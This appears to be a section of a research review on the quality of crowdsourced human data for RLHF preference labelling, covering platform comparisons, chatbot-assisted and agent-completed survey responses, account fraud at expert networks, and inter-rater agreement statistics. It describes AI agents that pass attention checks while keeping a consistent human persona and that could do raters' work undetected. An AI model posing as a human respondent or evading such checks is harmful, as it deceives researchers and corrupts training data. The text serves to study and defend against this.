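| Students | 73% | 0.69 | 53% | $0 |
| MTurk | 52% | 0.54 | 26% | $4.36 |

The easy checks barely distinguished the pools. On MTurk, 98% of workers could multiply three by four, and 94% selected "strongly agree" when told to. But only 76% gave a meaningful answer when asked which colour the consent form had mentioned, compared with 99% on Prolific, and barely half of the MTurk workers remembered the video. Asking people about something they have just read or watched seems to be a much better test of attention than telling them which answer to select.

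The figure of 26% for MTurk probably overstates the problem. To count as high-quality, a respondent had to connect from a location that nobody else in the sample shared, and almost half of MTurk's workers failed this test. Some may have been running several accounts, but others may have been housemates. The definition also excluded anyone who admitted to answering carelessly, which penalised people for being honest. However, MTurk also came last on the video and the repeated question, which were not part of the definition. After Douglas and colleagues adjusted for age, income, education and other characteristics, MTurk remained last on the combined measure, but Prolific's lead over CloudResearch was no longer statistically significant.

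OConnell's team, also independent, applied no quality filters to the roughly 350 people they recruited from each of MTurk and Prolific in 2022. They asked young adults to try out a fictional dating app, and then discarded participants in stages for problems such as being the wrong age or giving nonsensical written answers. Only 10% of the MTurk sample survived, and 44% of the Prolific sample. Default access to a recruited panel is evidently no guarantee of good data. About a third of the Prolific participants failed on the written answers alone, one of them by supplying a definition of the ocean. (The app was called OCEAN.)

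One stage of the screening came closer to preference labelling than anything else in these studies. Participants judged whether the people in 34 pictures were high or low in weight, and two of the pictures appeared twice. Among those who had passed the earlier stages, 33% on Prolific (76 of 229) and 41% on MTurk (26 of 64) contradicted themselves on at least one repeated picture, a small gap compared with the others. Some of the pictures may have been borderline, so participants who changed their answers may not have been careless. Still, the results suggest that even people who can write a sensible sentence about a task will often make the same quick judgement differently the second time.

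### The 2026 comparison

The most recent large study is *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), led by Gordon. His team recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 conditions from 10 platforms, and registered their plans in advance. They compared three kinds of supplier. Direct panels recruit and manage their own participants, marketplace aggregators resell access to people gathered by other suppliers, and hybrid networks mix the two approaches. (An aggregator is not the same as a crowdsourcing marketplace such as MTurk, where workers sign up with the site itself.)

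Direct panels did better than hybrid networks on nearly all measures of human data quality, and hybrid networks did better than aggregators. Direct panels cost more at the outset but were the cheapest once the researchers counted only respondents who met their quality thresholds. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reply to Westwood* that such panels keep control because they can follow the same person across many studies, verify the device and look for unusual patterns across the whole membership. This is presumably harder for a supplier that gets its participants from elsewhere.

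The study also looked for AI agents, meaning software that completes a task without human involvement. An automated check flagged 11–16% of responses on MTurk and no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged responses were mostly poor and looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of modern language models. Differences in quality between human respondents on different types of platform had several times as large an effect as agents or people using chatbots to help with their answers.

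Prolific funded this study too, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Two authors work for the company and a third used to advise it, while the remaining academics told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them. Prolific sells access to a direct panel, so the main result is good for its business. Registering the study in advance makes it harder to choose flattering measures afterwards, but doesn't prevent choosing them beforehand. The independent results from Douglas's team give the ranking some support. Qualtrics passed the team's survey on to other platforms without telling the researchers which ones, and its participants did worse overall than Prolific's.

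The claim about AI agents is harder to assess. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who had shown in 2025 that an AI agent could complete a survey and evade the usual checks, declined an invitation to work on Gordon's study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and that outsiders could not verify the claims because the company had not given them access to its detector. Prolific does have a financial stake, as its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, promotes its bot checks with a guarantee to repay customers twice the cost of any response found to come from an agent.

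Gordon's evidence for the detector is a pilot in which it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. This is a good result, but the sample is small enough that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, and the rate of missed agents could be roughly as high. False alarms at that rate could not explain the many detections on MTurk, but they could explain the figure of 1% or less elsewhere. The pilot tested only four commercial products and one agent that Prolific built, so it also shows little about how well the detector would catch an agent designed to evade it.

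Rothschild and colleagues, who include Gordon, complain in turn that Westwood has withheld the code for his agent. Both complaints seem fair, so outsiders cannot test either the agent or the defense against it.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) used their own tests on seven platforms. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, they report that between 6% and 41% of participants failed, compared with 2.4% of people they had verified in person. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Both teams found a high rate on MTurk, but the lowest rate in Zhang's study was about six times the highest rate Gordon's team reported outside MTurk. The two teams may have been detecting different things. A person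 who pastes questions into a chatbot could fail a test based on the answers but pass a test for automated software.

Gordon's team also gave their questionnaire to three AI chatbots, which outscored the human participants on nearly all measures. This is a problem for such comparisons because attention checks and comprehension questions were designed to catch people who do not read, and a chatbot processes all the text. A pool in which every participant copied the questions into a chatbot could rank first.

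### Screening with a first task

Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory, and found high-quality data on some online platforms but not on others. They recommend running a short baseline study open to a broad group, then inviting only those who did it well to the main study.

Anthropic used a rougher version of this method when it let many MTurk workers talk to its models and kept the ones who wrote well. The method should suit preference labelling better than surveys, because the cost of a ten-minute baseline is trivial if the people who pass go on to label for weeks, whereas it roughly doubles the paid work when the main study is a single ten-minute questionnaire.

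The usefulness of a baseline depends on what it measures. People can pass a short test by luck. In the dating-app study, for instance, someone guessing at random would have a one in four chance of answering consistently on both repeated pictures. A baseline that rewards people for sharing the researchers' opinions would have the same problem as OpenAI's screening test, which could favour the like-minded over the careful. Questions about what a passage said are safer than questions about which of two passages is better.

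### From questionnaires to preference labels

The questionnaires from Peer's, Douglas's and OConnell's teams typically took about 9 to 13 minutes. OpenAI's busiest WebGPT raters probably did a task of similar length more than 2,000 times each. Douglas's team cites earlier research that found people become less careful as a survey goes on. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) argue in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers* that data quality depends heavily on study design. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Pluses and Pitfalls of Online Research* relays advice to keep online tasks brief, accessible and engaging, and to avoid 40 minutes of repetition. Preference labelling by its nature goes against most of this advice, so attention scores from short surveys probably overstate how careful raters are in their third week.

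Raters may lose a steady income if they are careless, a risk that survey participants don't face because they leave after one payment. But a long contract also gives raters time to learn what the checks look like. Practice may already explain some of the high scores in the surveys, since the typical CloudResearch participant in Douglas's study reported taking 40 surveys in the previous week.

Careless raters are also harder to catch than careless survey participants. A survey designer can include as many questions with known answers as they like, but a choice between two chatbot responses often has no known correct answer, and a rater who clicks at random will agree with a careful one half the time.

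The honesty scores carry over least well to RLHF rating. The number task pays people to make a false claim, whereas raters earn the same whichever answer they choose. Raters are more tempted to lie about whether they checked the references, have a chemistry degree or worked for six hours. A pool with a poor honesty score may therefore give a buyer more trouble over credentials and timesheets than over preferences.

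Comprehension is probably the best guide to how well a pool will do rating work, because raters have to follow long instructions with many exceptions. The picture-counting task tested this on a small scale. If more than half of an unfiltered pool cannot explain two paragraphs of instructions, the pool is unlikely to apply a long guideline document correctly. The exact percentages are less likely to carry over to rating work.

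None of these comparisons includes an expert network, and no equivalent test of Surge AI, Mercor or Outlier appears to be public. The researchers' methods help to explain why. Peer's team considered only suppliers that let them use their own survey software and pay bonuses to participants, which ruled out YouGov and SurveyMonkey Audience. A company that sells finished data under contract would be even harder to include. OpenAI's comparison of its screened and unscreened contractors is the closest to an exception, but both groups came from the same vendors, and it measured agreement rather than attention.

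## AI-written answers and false identities

Most of the platform comparisons assumed that participants did their own work, even if they did it badly, but a buyer of preference labels cannot be sure of that. A rater may ask a chatbot which answer is better and submit its choice, or an AI agent may do the whole job. A person may also do the work themselves but use someone else's account or claim a degree they do not have.

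### What happens to the label

A rater can sometimes consult a chatbot without making the label worse. Someone comparing two explanations of American presidential elections, for example, may ask the chatbot how many electors there are, and will probably choose better as a result. But if the chatbot makes the choice, the buyer pays a human wage for a judgment it could have got directly from a model for much less, and does not know which model supplied it.

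Such verdicts can also push the reward model in a consistent direction. Suppose 100 raters are evenly split between a cautious reply and a direct one, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives both replies the same reward. If ten raters, five from each side, start copying a chatbot that always prefers caution, the split becomes 55 to 45 and the fitted difference in reward rises from zero to ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If 30 raters copy it, again half from each side, the split is 65 to 35 and the difference is about 0.62. Had those raters clicked at random instead, the difference would have stayed near zero. A model trained on these rewards would learn the chatbot's preference for caution, although the raters as a group had no such preference.

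It is harder to say how uniform chatbots' choices are in practice. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and asked whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 respondents they suspected of using a chatbot, 16 chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153 people in the comparison. The suspected chatbot users also gave more similar answers about drones, and asked for personal data to be deleted about a third as often. However, the reported rates imply that 41 of the 46 came from MTurk and nearly all of the other 153 from Prolific, so part of the contrast may be between two groups of people. The dinner answers are better evidence of chatbot use, because ChatGPT also often chose Leonardo when Xu and Malkin asked it the same question.

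Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, warns that answers shaped by a model can make opinions look less extreme and eventually enter the training data of later models. In RLHF they enter it directly, since the answers are the training data. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often models shape preference labels, so the best evidence again comes from surveys and other online studies.

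An AI agent has much the same effect as a rater who copies every verdict, but one operator could run the agent on many accounts at once.

A rater with a false identity may still give good labels. A mathematician in Nairobi who works on a Canadian's account may judge a proof as well as the Canadian would, or better. But a buyer who wanted Canadian opinions does not get them, and one who paid for a doctor's judgement may get a layperson's guess. The problem is worse when one person holds several accounts. If the buyer collects three labels for each comparison and follows the majority, a consistent rater with two of the three accounts decides every comparison, and the matching labels look to the buyer like agreement between independent people.

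### What workers typed into ChatGPT

Most estimates of chatbot use rely on people's own admissions or on indirect signs, such as the style of an answer. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) uses workers' ChatGPT histories, which are better evidence. In an earlier, unrelated study, 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories. The team asked them for their Prolific records as well, and 425 agreed, of whom 408 had usable data. The records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026, or about 1,750 per person.

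The researchers first found 12,564 submissions, or 1.76% of the total, during which the worker had sent ChatGPT a message. They then used a language model to identify, from the messages, the submissions where ChatGPT had supplied at least part of the requested response. They excluded workers who asked about something unrelated or only had ChatGPT polish an answer they had already written. That left 7,100 assisted submissions, or 1.0% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.72% to 1.32%.

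Sehgal checked 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the language model on 88. Even if all the disagreements were errors in the same direction, the overall rate would change by only about 0.2 percentage points, because the model classified only a small share of the submissions.

Although assisted submissions were rare, 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on at least one. Only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. The top 5% of workers, 21 people, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and removing them would reduce the overall rate from 1.0% to 0.4%. These figures imply that even these 21 used ChatGPT on only 5% to 6% of their combined total of roughly 82,000 submissions.

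Workers also tended to use ChatGPT for only part of a task. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker had a single exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically less than a third of the time spent on the study. Assistance was more common on longer and better-paid tasks and among people who used ChatGPT more in general. It did not become detectably more common over the three years.

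About half of the assisted submissions (52.6%) involved what Sehgal and colleagues call bounded responses, such as choices, ratings and exact answers, and 55.1% involved something subjective or personal, including attitudes, preferences and evaluations. Preference labels are usually both. The researchers don't report what share of all choices had assistance, so these figures don't show that a choice is as tempting to delegate as an essay. If most Prolific studies consist mainly of multiple-choice questions, the rate of assistance on those questions could still be very low. But a detector for written text will miss a good deal of the assisted work, and Prolific's optional check for chatbot answers covers only open-ended questions.

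Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the unassisted ones. Some of the payments for assisted work were presumably proper, as the team counted assistance whether or not the study allowed it and usually could not see the study's policy. But in 60 submissions that researchers had either paid for or rejected, the worker's chat showed that the study had explicitly forbidden AI, and researchers had paid for all 60. This sample is small and can include only workers who pasted the prohibition into ChatGPT.

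The study received no funding from Prolific, and its authors declare no competing interests. It covered only one platform and one chatbot. It could have missed some AI use, since 76.5% of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month, and conversations that workers had deleted would presumably be missing too. The donors were all regular ChatGPT users, however, which would tend to raise the rate. They were also volunteers, and people who delegate a lot of their paid work to a chatbot have good reason not to hand over the evidence. But the donors did not know, when they gave their chat histories, that anyone would later ask for their Prolific records, and those who refused this second request had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed.

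The same team also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers who had not been selected for using AI. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said they had used an AI tool to help complete a study. Most of the sample instead took part in a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without revealing their individual answers. One group counts how many of three harmless statements are true of them, and another does the same with a sensitive statement added. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. That estimate was 14.2%, not significantly higher than the figure from direct questioning.

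Both figures seem low compared with the chat histories. About 63% of Prolific workers use ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of them had used it on a study, the same share as among the donors, the total would be at least 43%. The donors may have been unusually active and so had more chances to use it at least once. Others may have forgotten asking a chatbot a single question two years earlier. Embarrassment doesn't seem to be the main reason, since anonymity made little difference. Whatever the reason, asking raters whether they have ever used AI looks like a poor way to find out.

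### Why the estimates run from 1% to over 80%

Other researchers have reported much higher rates. Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of Prolific participants and 84% of MTurk participants in their standard survey of using a chatbot. They also cite an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33–46% of MTurk workers used a language model when summarising a text. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question.

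| Source | People and task | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | 408 ChatGPT users on Prolific, studies of all kinds | ChatGPT supplied part of an answer, according to chat histories | 1% of submissions; 68% of people at least once |
| Xu and Malkin | 50 people on Prolific, five-minute survey | Suspicious copying and pasting, or admitting AI use | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | 49 people on MTurk, the same survey | The same | 84% |
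| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk workers, summarising a text | Text classifier and keystroke records | 33–46% |
| Rilla and colleagues | Pilot study, one page with an open question | Any copying or pasting | 45% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Surveys on seven platforms | Failing a test for AI agents | 6–41% |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Sehgal's data gives a rate of 68% for people but 1% for submissions. Each person took the Prolific survey once, so its 8% is a share of submissions as well as of people, and should be compared with the 1%. That 8% is only four people out of 50, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Xu and Malkin also ran a ten-minute version on Prolific and flagged one person in 50, which gives 5% for the two versions together. The remaining gap is not very surprising, because their survey required written answers and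 many of the studies in Sehgal's records probably did not.

How tempting it is for workers to use a chatbot depends heavily on the task. Summarizing is among the easiest tasks to hand over, since the text is already on the screen and the worker only has to paste it in. Preference labelling is somewhat tempting for similar reasons, because the prompt and both replies are on the screen, reading them is slow, and the question is short. But a lazy rater can click one of the two buttons without reading, which takes even less effort than copying the prompt and replies into a chatbot. Many buyers also ask for a written reason for each choice, which makes using a chatbot more attractive again.

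Xu and Malkin's results suggest that some people use a chatbot for written answers and click through the other questions. Their survey included a multiple-choice question that tested whether respondents had understood a paragraph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected chatbot users did, compared with 91% of the others. If raters behave like this, a reviewer could see a careful, well-written reason for a choice that the rater made at random.

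Xu and Malkin provide the cleanest comparison of MTurk and Prolific because they used the same survey, admission rules and definition on both. The gap of 76 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance in small samples. But chatbot use may not have been the only problem on MTurk. About 41% of its respondents connected from closely related internet addresses, which can be a sign of organised work, while none on Prolific did. Also, 39% of the MTurk respondents said they had used AI, but some may have clicked that answer without reading. MTurk has since closed, so its 84% can't be used to predict what buyers will find on sites that are still open.

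The detection methods have different weaknesses. People copy and paste for many innocent reasons, such as looking up a word, so the 45% in Rilla's pilot is an upper limit on AI use. Xu and Malkin used a stricter rule. They flagged anyone who both copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, and anyone who pasted text for every open-ended question. This rule would miss someone who gave the chatbot a screenshot and pasted in only an occasional answer, and it would wrongly flag someone who drafted every answer in a word processor. Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used a chatbot, so they could not work out how often either error occurred. All 150 of their Prolific participants denied using AI, including the five they had flagged.

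False alarms inflate low estimates proportionally more than high ones. If Zhang's tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of humans, as they did in person, the platform with the lowest failure rate, 6%, would really have about 3.7% agents, and the platform with the highest, 41%, would have about 39.5%. This correction may be too small, because people probably concentrate better with a researcher present than at home.

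Researchers who use crowdworkers often rely on cruder signs. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, of whom 100 had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Evaluating the output of AI models was the most common purpose, and 58 of the 100 had done it. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed chatbot answers in their data. Of these 44, 28 named unusually fast completion as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspects were, if anything, slower than other respondents, taking about ten minutes compared with six, although the difference was not statistically significant. A buyer who removes the fastest raters may be removing skimmers and keeping the people who consult a chatbot. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey about AI use.)

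Knowing the rate of AI assistance would not be enough to determine how much harm it does. Sehgal's team cites two simulations from other studies. In one, assistance on 10% of answers shrank an experiment's effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, as would happen if the assisted answers showed no effect. In the other, assistance on only 4.4% of answers inflated an estimate by 2.3 percentage points, which would require those answers to differ from the rest by about 52 points on average. Answers that lean strongly in one direction can therefore do more damage than a larger number of uninformative ones. Preference labels face this risk if a chatbot consistently favors certain kinds of responses.

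The 1% average is also a poor guide to any one project. When a handful of people supply half of the labels, as they did for WebGPT, the project's rate depends mostly on whether any of them lets a chatbot make their choices.

### Whether AI agents are already taking part

The AI agent in Westwood's 2025 study passed 99.8% of standard attention checks while maintaining a consistent human persona (abstract in District of Columbia Sociological Society, *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025). The dispute since then has been over whether people are using such agents on real platforms, and if so, how many.

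Rothschild and colleagues, in their reply to Westwood, accuse him and others of conflating three cases. In the first, a person uses a chatbot to help with some answers. In the second, a person opens a survey and sends an agent to complete it. In the third, an agent holds its own account, gets invitations and completes studies week after week with no human involved. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. An agent with its own account would have to evade the long-term monitoring that, in their view, protects direct panels.

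The distinction is useful, but it is less reassuring for preference labelling than for surveys, because the second case is the biggest risk for a buyer of labels. A real person with a real degree could pass the interview and the identity check, then leave an agent to do the weeks of work that follow. The platform might still detect the agent from its long record of the person's behaviour, if the agent worked at odd hours or at an inhuman pace, but only if it checked for such signs.

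Westwood and his co-author Samuel Frederick maintained in 2026 that AI contamination of surveys was real and substantial. Rothschild's team objects that Westwood and Frederick's rate of suspected chatbot help is probably too high, because they do not appear to have first applied the routine checks that most researchers use. The team also objects that they did not publish the questionnaire or the analysis. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's side, rejected the team's reply in May 2026. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. These ties do not show that the argument is wrong, and the request for the questionnaire seems reasonable whoever makes it.

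Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots were present in one of their own Prolific datasets, based on patterns in participants' response times from one trial to the next. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they have since accepted a critic's demonstration that these patterns were not enough to show that bots were present, but they still consider online behavioral studies to be at risk.

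Xu and Malkin found no agents among their respondents, but they collected their data in July and August 2025, before agents that control a web browser were generally available. When they later tried commercial agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity on their survey, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer questions meant for humans. However, someone who wants to cheat can look for one that will answer.

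There is little evidence so far of agents in large numbers on the better panels. Gordon's study found almost none outside MTurk, and the lowest rate in Zhang's study was not far above its false alarm rate. But these findings could soon be out of date. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead, and Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, accepts that the capability is real and will improve. People also have more to gain from using agents for labelling than for surveys. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for a five-minute task, whereas a contract to rate answers can last for weeks.

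Some survey respondents who look like bots are people. The Association for Psychological Science reports that Litman, whose earlier comparison of platforms was sponsored by CloudResearch, invited such respondents to video interviews. His team had already noticed that their answers were not random. For example, they said yes more often than no, which helps people qualify for more studies, and guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number. The interviews confirmed that the respondents were human, and Litman found evidence of a worldwide industry of people who make money by filling in surveys. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who was not involved in Gordon's study, is quoted by Retraction Watch and considers coordinated fraud by humans a bigger problem than chatbots.

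### Borrowed accounts and unchecked degrees at expert networks

Expert networks should be less exposed to this sort of fraud because they interview applicants and ask for credentials. But fraudsters also have more to gain from them, because they pay more than surveys do. Some also pay different rates in different countries, so a worker in a poor country could earn more with an account registered in a rich one.

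To investigate the trade, an AlgorithmWatch reporter advertised on Facebook as the owner of an Outlier account who wanted somebody else to do the work for 40% of the earnings. Six people from Kenya responded. One said he was already working on a Canadian's account for half of the pay, and offered to do tasks in mathematics, chemistry and biology. Another claimed to manage a team that could handle physics accounts, and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. In a separate test, a reporter paid $100 for an account and never received it, so some of the accounts for sale probably did not exist.

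These conversations show that people sell and share accounts, but they don't show how many succeed, and the sellers had every reason to exaggerate. AlgorithmWatch also saw advertisements for Prolific accounts, so a recruited panel's identity check doesn't end the trade either. The check can confirm that a real person opened the account, but someone else may be using it a month later.

Outlier did not say directly whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. It replied that every contributor must pass identity verification, that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud, and that it investigates and closes suspicious accounts. The case of the man with 40 blocked accounts partly supports the last claim.

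Briefly's *AI training is booming*, a summary of reporting by Business Insider, describes at least 100 Facebook groups offering real or fake accounts and about 40 removals for breaching Facebook's policies. It also mentions internal records of Scale AI, Outlier's parent company, fighting such fraud and restricting users from some countries. Country bans exclude honest experts along with dishonest ones, and give the honest ones a reason to borrow an account.

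The most detailed allegations about work for an AI developer come from a June 2025 investigation by Inc. magazine, which Landymore's scathing article *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes. The investigation concerned Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme that was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI systems. According to internal documents from between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what Scale called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. A former manager at Remotasks, another Scale platform, told Inc. that clients had asked for people with particular degrees but nobody checked whether contributors had them. The manager also recalled Scale assigning 800 spammers to one team. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid, and that some came back after Scale had removed them.

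A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the documents showed the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The two positions are partly compatible, because the documents describe what contributors sent to Scale, while the company's assurance is about what Scale sent to Google. Without the delivered data, outsiders cannot tell how much spam reached Google. The allegations also concern a period that ended more than two years ago and rest partly on accounts from anonymous former workers, who may have had grievances.

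Scale's attempts to catch cheats may have harmed honest raters too. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text. Xu and Malkin cite several studies in which such detectors proved unreliable, especially on short answers. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reports that Scale files, which anyone with the link could open, listed some contractors as cheating and others as mistakenly banned. A false accusation is serious for an expert who depends on the work, and it can mean the buyer loses a good rater.

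No one appears to have published a measured rate of false identities, false credentials or AI-assisted answers at any expert network. The rate can't be calculated from counts of Facebook groups and blocked accounts, because nobody outside the companies knows the total number of accounts, and a company that blocks more of them may have more fraud or may be better at finding it. To measure the rate, a network could copy Litman and video-call a random sample of its raters, without warning, to ask about the work they had submitted that morning.

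## How far raters agree

A buyer who cannot watch raters work can still give two of them the same comparison and see whether they choose the same answer. This test needs no answer key, and OpenAI reported the results for both WebGPT and InstructGPT. The agreement rate is easy to misread, though, because it depends on luck, shared habits and differences in taste as well as on how carefully the raters work.

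### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. If two raters compare the same 100 pairs of answers and pick the same winner in 73 of them, their raw agreement is 73%. But two people choosing by coin toss would match on about 50 pairs, so much of the 73% could be luck.

Chance-corrected agreement allows for this. Its best-known form for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

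κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means raters matched no more often than chance, and 1 means they always matched. With two answers that win equally often, chance agreement is 0.50, so 73% raw agreement gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.46. If raters instead pick the best of four answers, chance agreement is 0.25, and 38% raw agreement gives a kappa of (0.38 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.17.

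Chance agreement also depends on how often raters use each label. Two raters who each call 90% of replies harmless would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so raw agreement of 82% would give a kappa of zero. Preference labels mostly avoid this problem if the two answers appear in random order, because neither position should then win much more often than the other.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, even when each one labels only some of the items. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and its values are interpreted much like those of kappa.

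### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement can also give a rough idea of how often raters are right. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each rater finds it with probability a. Two raters match if both are right, which happens with probability a², or if both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − a)². So:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Competent raters agree with each other less often than they are right, because they disagree whenever only one of them makes a mistake. Two raters who are each right on 90% of comparisons agree on only 82% of them. Similarly, 72% agreement implies that each rater is right about 83% of the time.

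The formula assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, which is often untrue. If every rater chose the longer answer, they would always agree, however bad the longer answers were. Variation in difficulty also distorts the estimate. If half the comparisons are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other half so close that everyone guesses, agreement will be 75%. The formula would then give an accuracy of 85%, although the raters were right on only 75% of items.

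It also assumes that a right answer exists. Suppose there is none, and that 83% of people prefer one answer in each pair while 17% prefer the other. Two people picked at random will again agree 72% of the time, so we cannot tell from this figure whether the minority are mistaken or have different tastes.

### Figures from early RLHF projects

The lowest published figures come from a project that OpenAI ran in 2019 with raters from Scale AI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked them to pick the best of four texts. One task was to choose the happiest continuation of a passage, and another was to choose the best summary of a Reddit post. Pairs of raters agreed on 38% of the continuations and 46% of the summaries. Two of the researchers, labelling a sample of 100 items for each task, agreed with each other on 62% and 61%. (The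 main text of the paper describes the 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and raters, but the fuller breakdown in its appendix assigns them to pairs of raters.)

The accuracy formula changes with four options, because two raters who are both wrong may have picked different wrong answers. If mistakes are spread evenly across the other three texts, agreement is a² + (1 − a)²/3. The raters would have picked the best continuation about 56% of the time and the best summary about 65% of the time, compared with about 78% for the researchers. Scale had changed its usual quality system for the project, partly to return labels very quickly.

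OpenAI returned to Reddit summaries the following year with a simpler choice between two. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, also kept in closer contact with their raters, and found that pairs of them agreed 72% of the time in the training data. The figures for later projects are similar, except for Anthropic's:

| Project | Where the raters came from | Options | Who was compared | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
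|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, happy continuations (2019) | Scale AI | 4 | Raters with each other | 38% | 0.17 |
| OpenAI, Reddit summaries (2019) | Scale AI | 4 | Raters with each other | 46% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI, Reddit summaries (2020) | Upwork, Scale AI, Lionbridge | 2 | Raters with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| WebGPT (2021) | Upwork, Surge AI | 2, or a tie | Raters with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
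| InstructGPT, screened raters (2022) | Upwork, Scale AI | 2 | Raters with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, raters who took no screening test (2022) | Upwork, Scale AI | 2 | Raters with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic (2022) | MTurk, Upwork | 2 | Raters with researchers | 63% | 0.26 |

Agreement rates that look similar are not quite comparable, because studies treat ties differently. In WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues allowed ties, and counted half an agreement when one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. They pick the same winner in 60 and opposite winners in 14, and in the other 26 only one of them calls a tie. The WebGPT rule gives 73% agreement (60 + 13 out of 100). Leaving out the ties, as Stiennon and colleagues did when comparing raters with researchers, gives 81% (60 out of 74). Counting every tie against a winner as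 a disagreement gives 60%.

In the InstructGPT study, raters who had not taken OpenAI's screening test unexpectedly agreed with each other more than those who had. The 4.7-point gap exceeds the margins of error that Ouyang and colleagues report. The unscreened group supplied no training data, so it may have judged easier pairs, such as answers from two models of very different quality. The test also selected for agreement with OpenAI's researchers, particularly on sensitive text, and may have done little to increase agreement among raters on ordinary requests.

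Anthropic's 63% is the only figure in the table that involves a crowdsourcing marketplace, but it is weak evidence against marketplaces. The raters came from Upwork as well as MTurk, and the conversations were open-ended. It also measures agreement between raters and researchers, who may have had a different idea of helpfulness.

The choice of items can matter more than any of this. In the 2020 summarisation project, agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. That 20-point range is wider than the range of two-option figures in the table. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a vendor's agreement rate without a description of the items.

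### Pooling labels and dropping weak raters

If raters make independent mistakes, collecting several labels for each item should help. Stiennon's team tested this on the part of their data where enough raters had judged the same pairs. A single rater's label matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the most common label among three raters matched 77% of the time.

This is close to what the accuracy formula predicts. If three raters are each right 83% of the time (a = 0.83), their majority is right about 92% of the time (a³ + 3a²(1 − a)). The 72% match rate with single labels implies that the researchers are also right about 83% of the time, so the majority should match them on about 78% of items (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17). Even perfect labels would match these researchers only 83% of the time, so a rise of five points could represent a large improvement in the labels.

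The result also suggests that raters disagreed on some pairs where they were not all guessing, since pooling three guesses would not have raised the match with the researchers. But pooling cannot separate mistakes from minority tastes. If 17% of people prefer the other summary, a majority vote of three raters will usually hide that preference. This helps a developer that wants raters to extend its own judgement, but it removes information that a developer would need to learn how opinion divides.

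Stiennon and colleagues report that excluding workers with lower agreement rates did not make the reward model more accurate. Labels that raters had given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them still improved the model.

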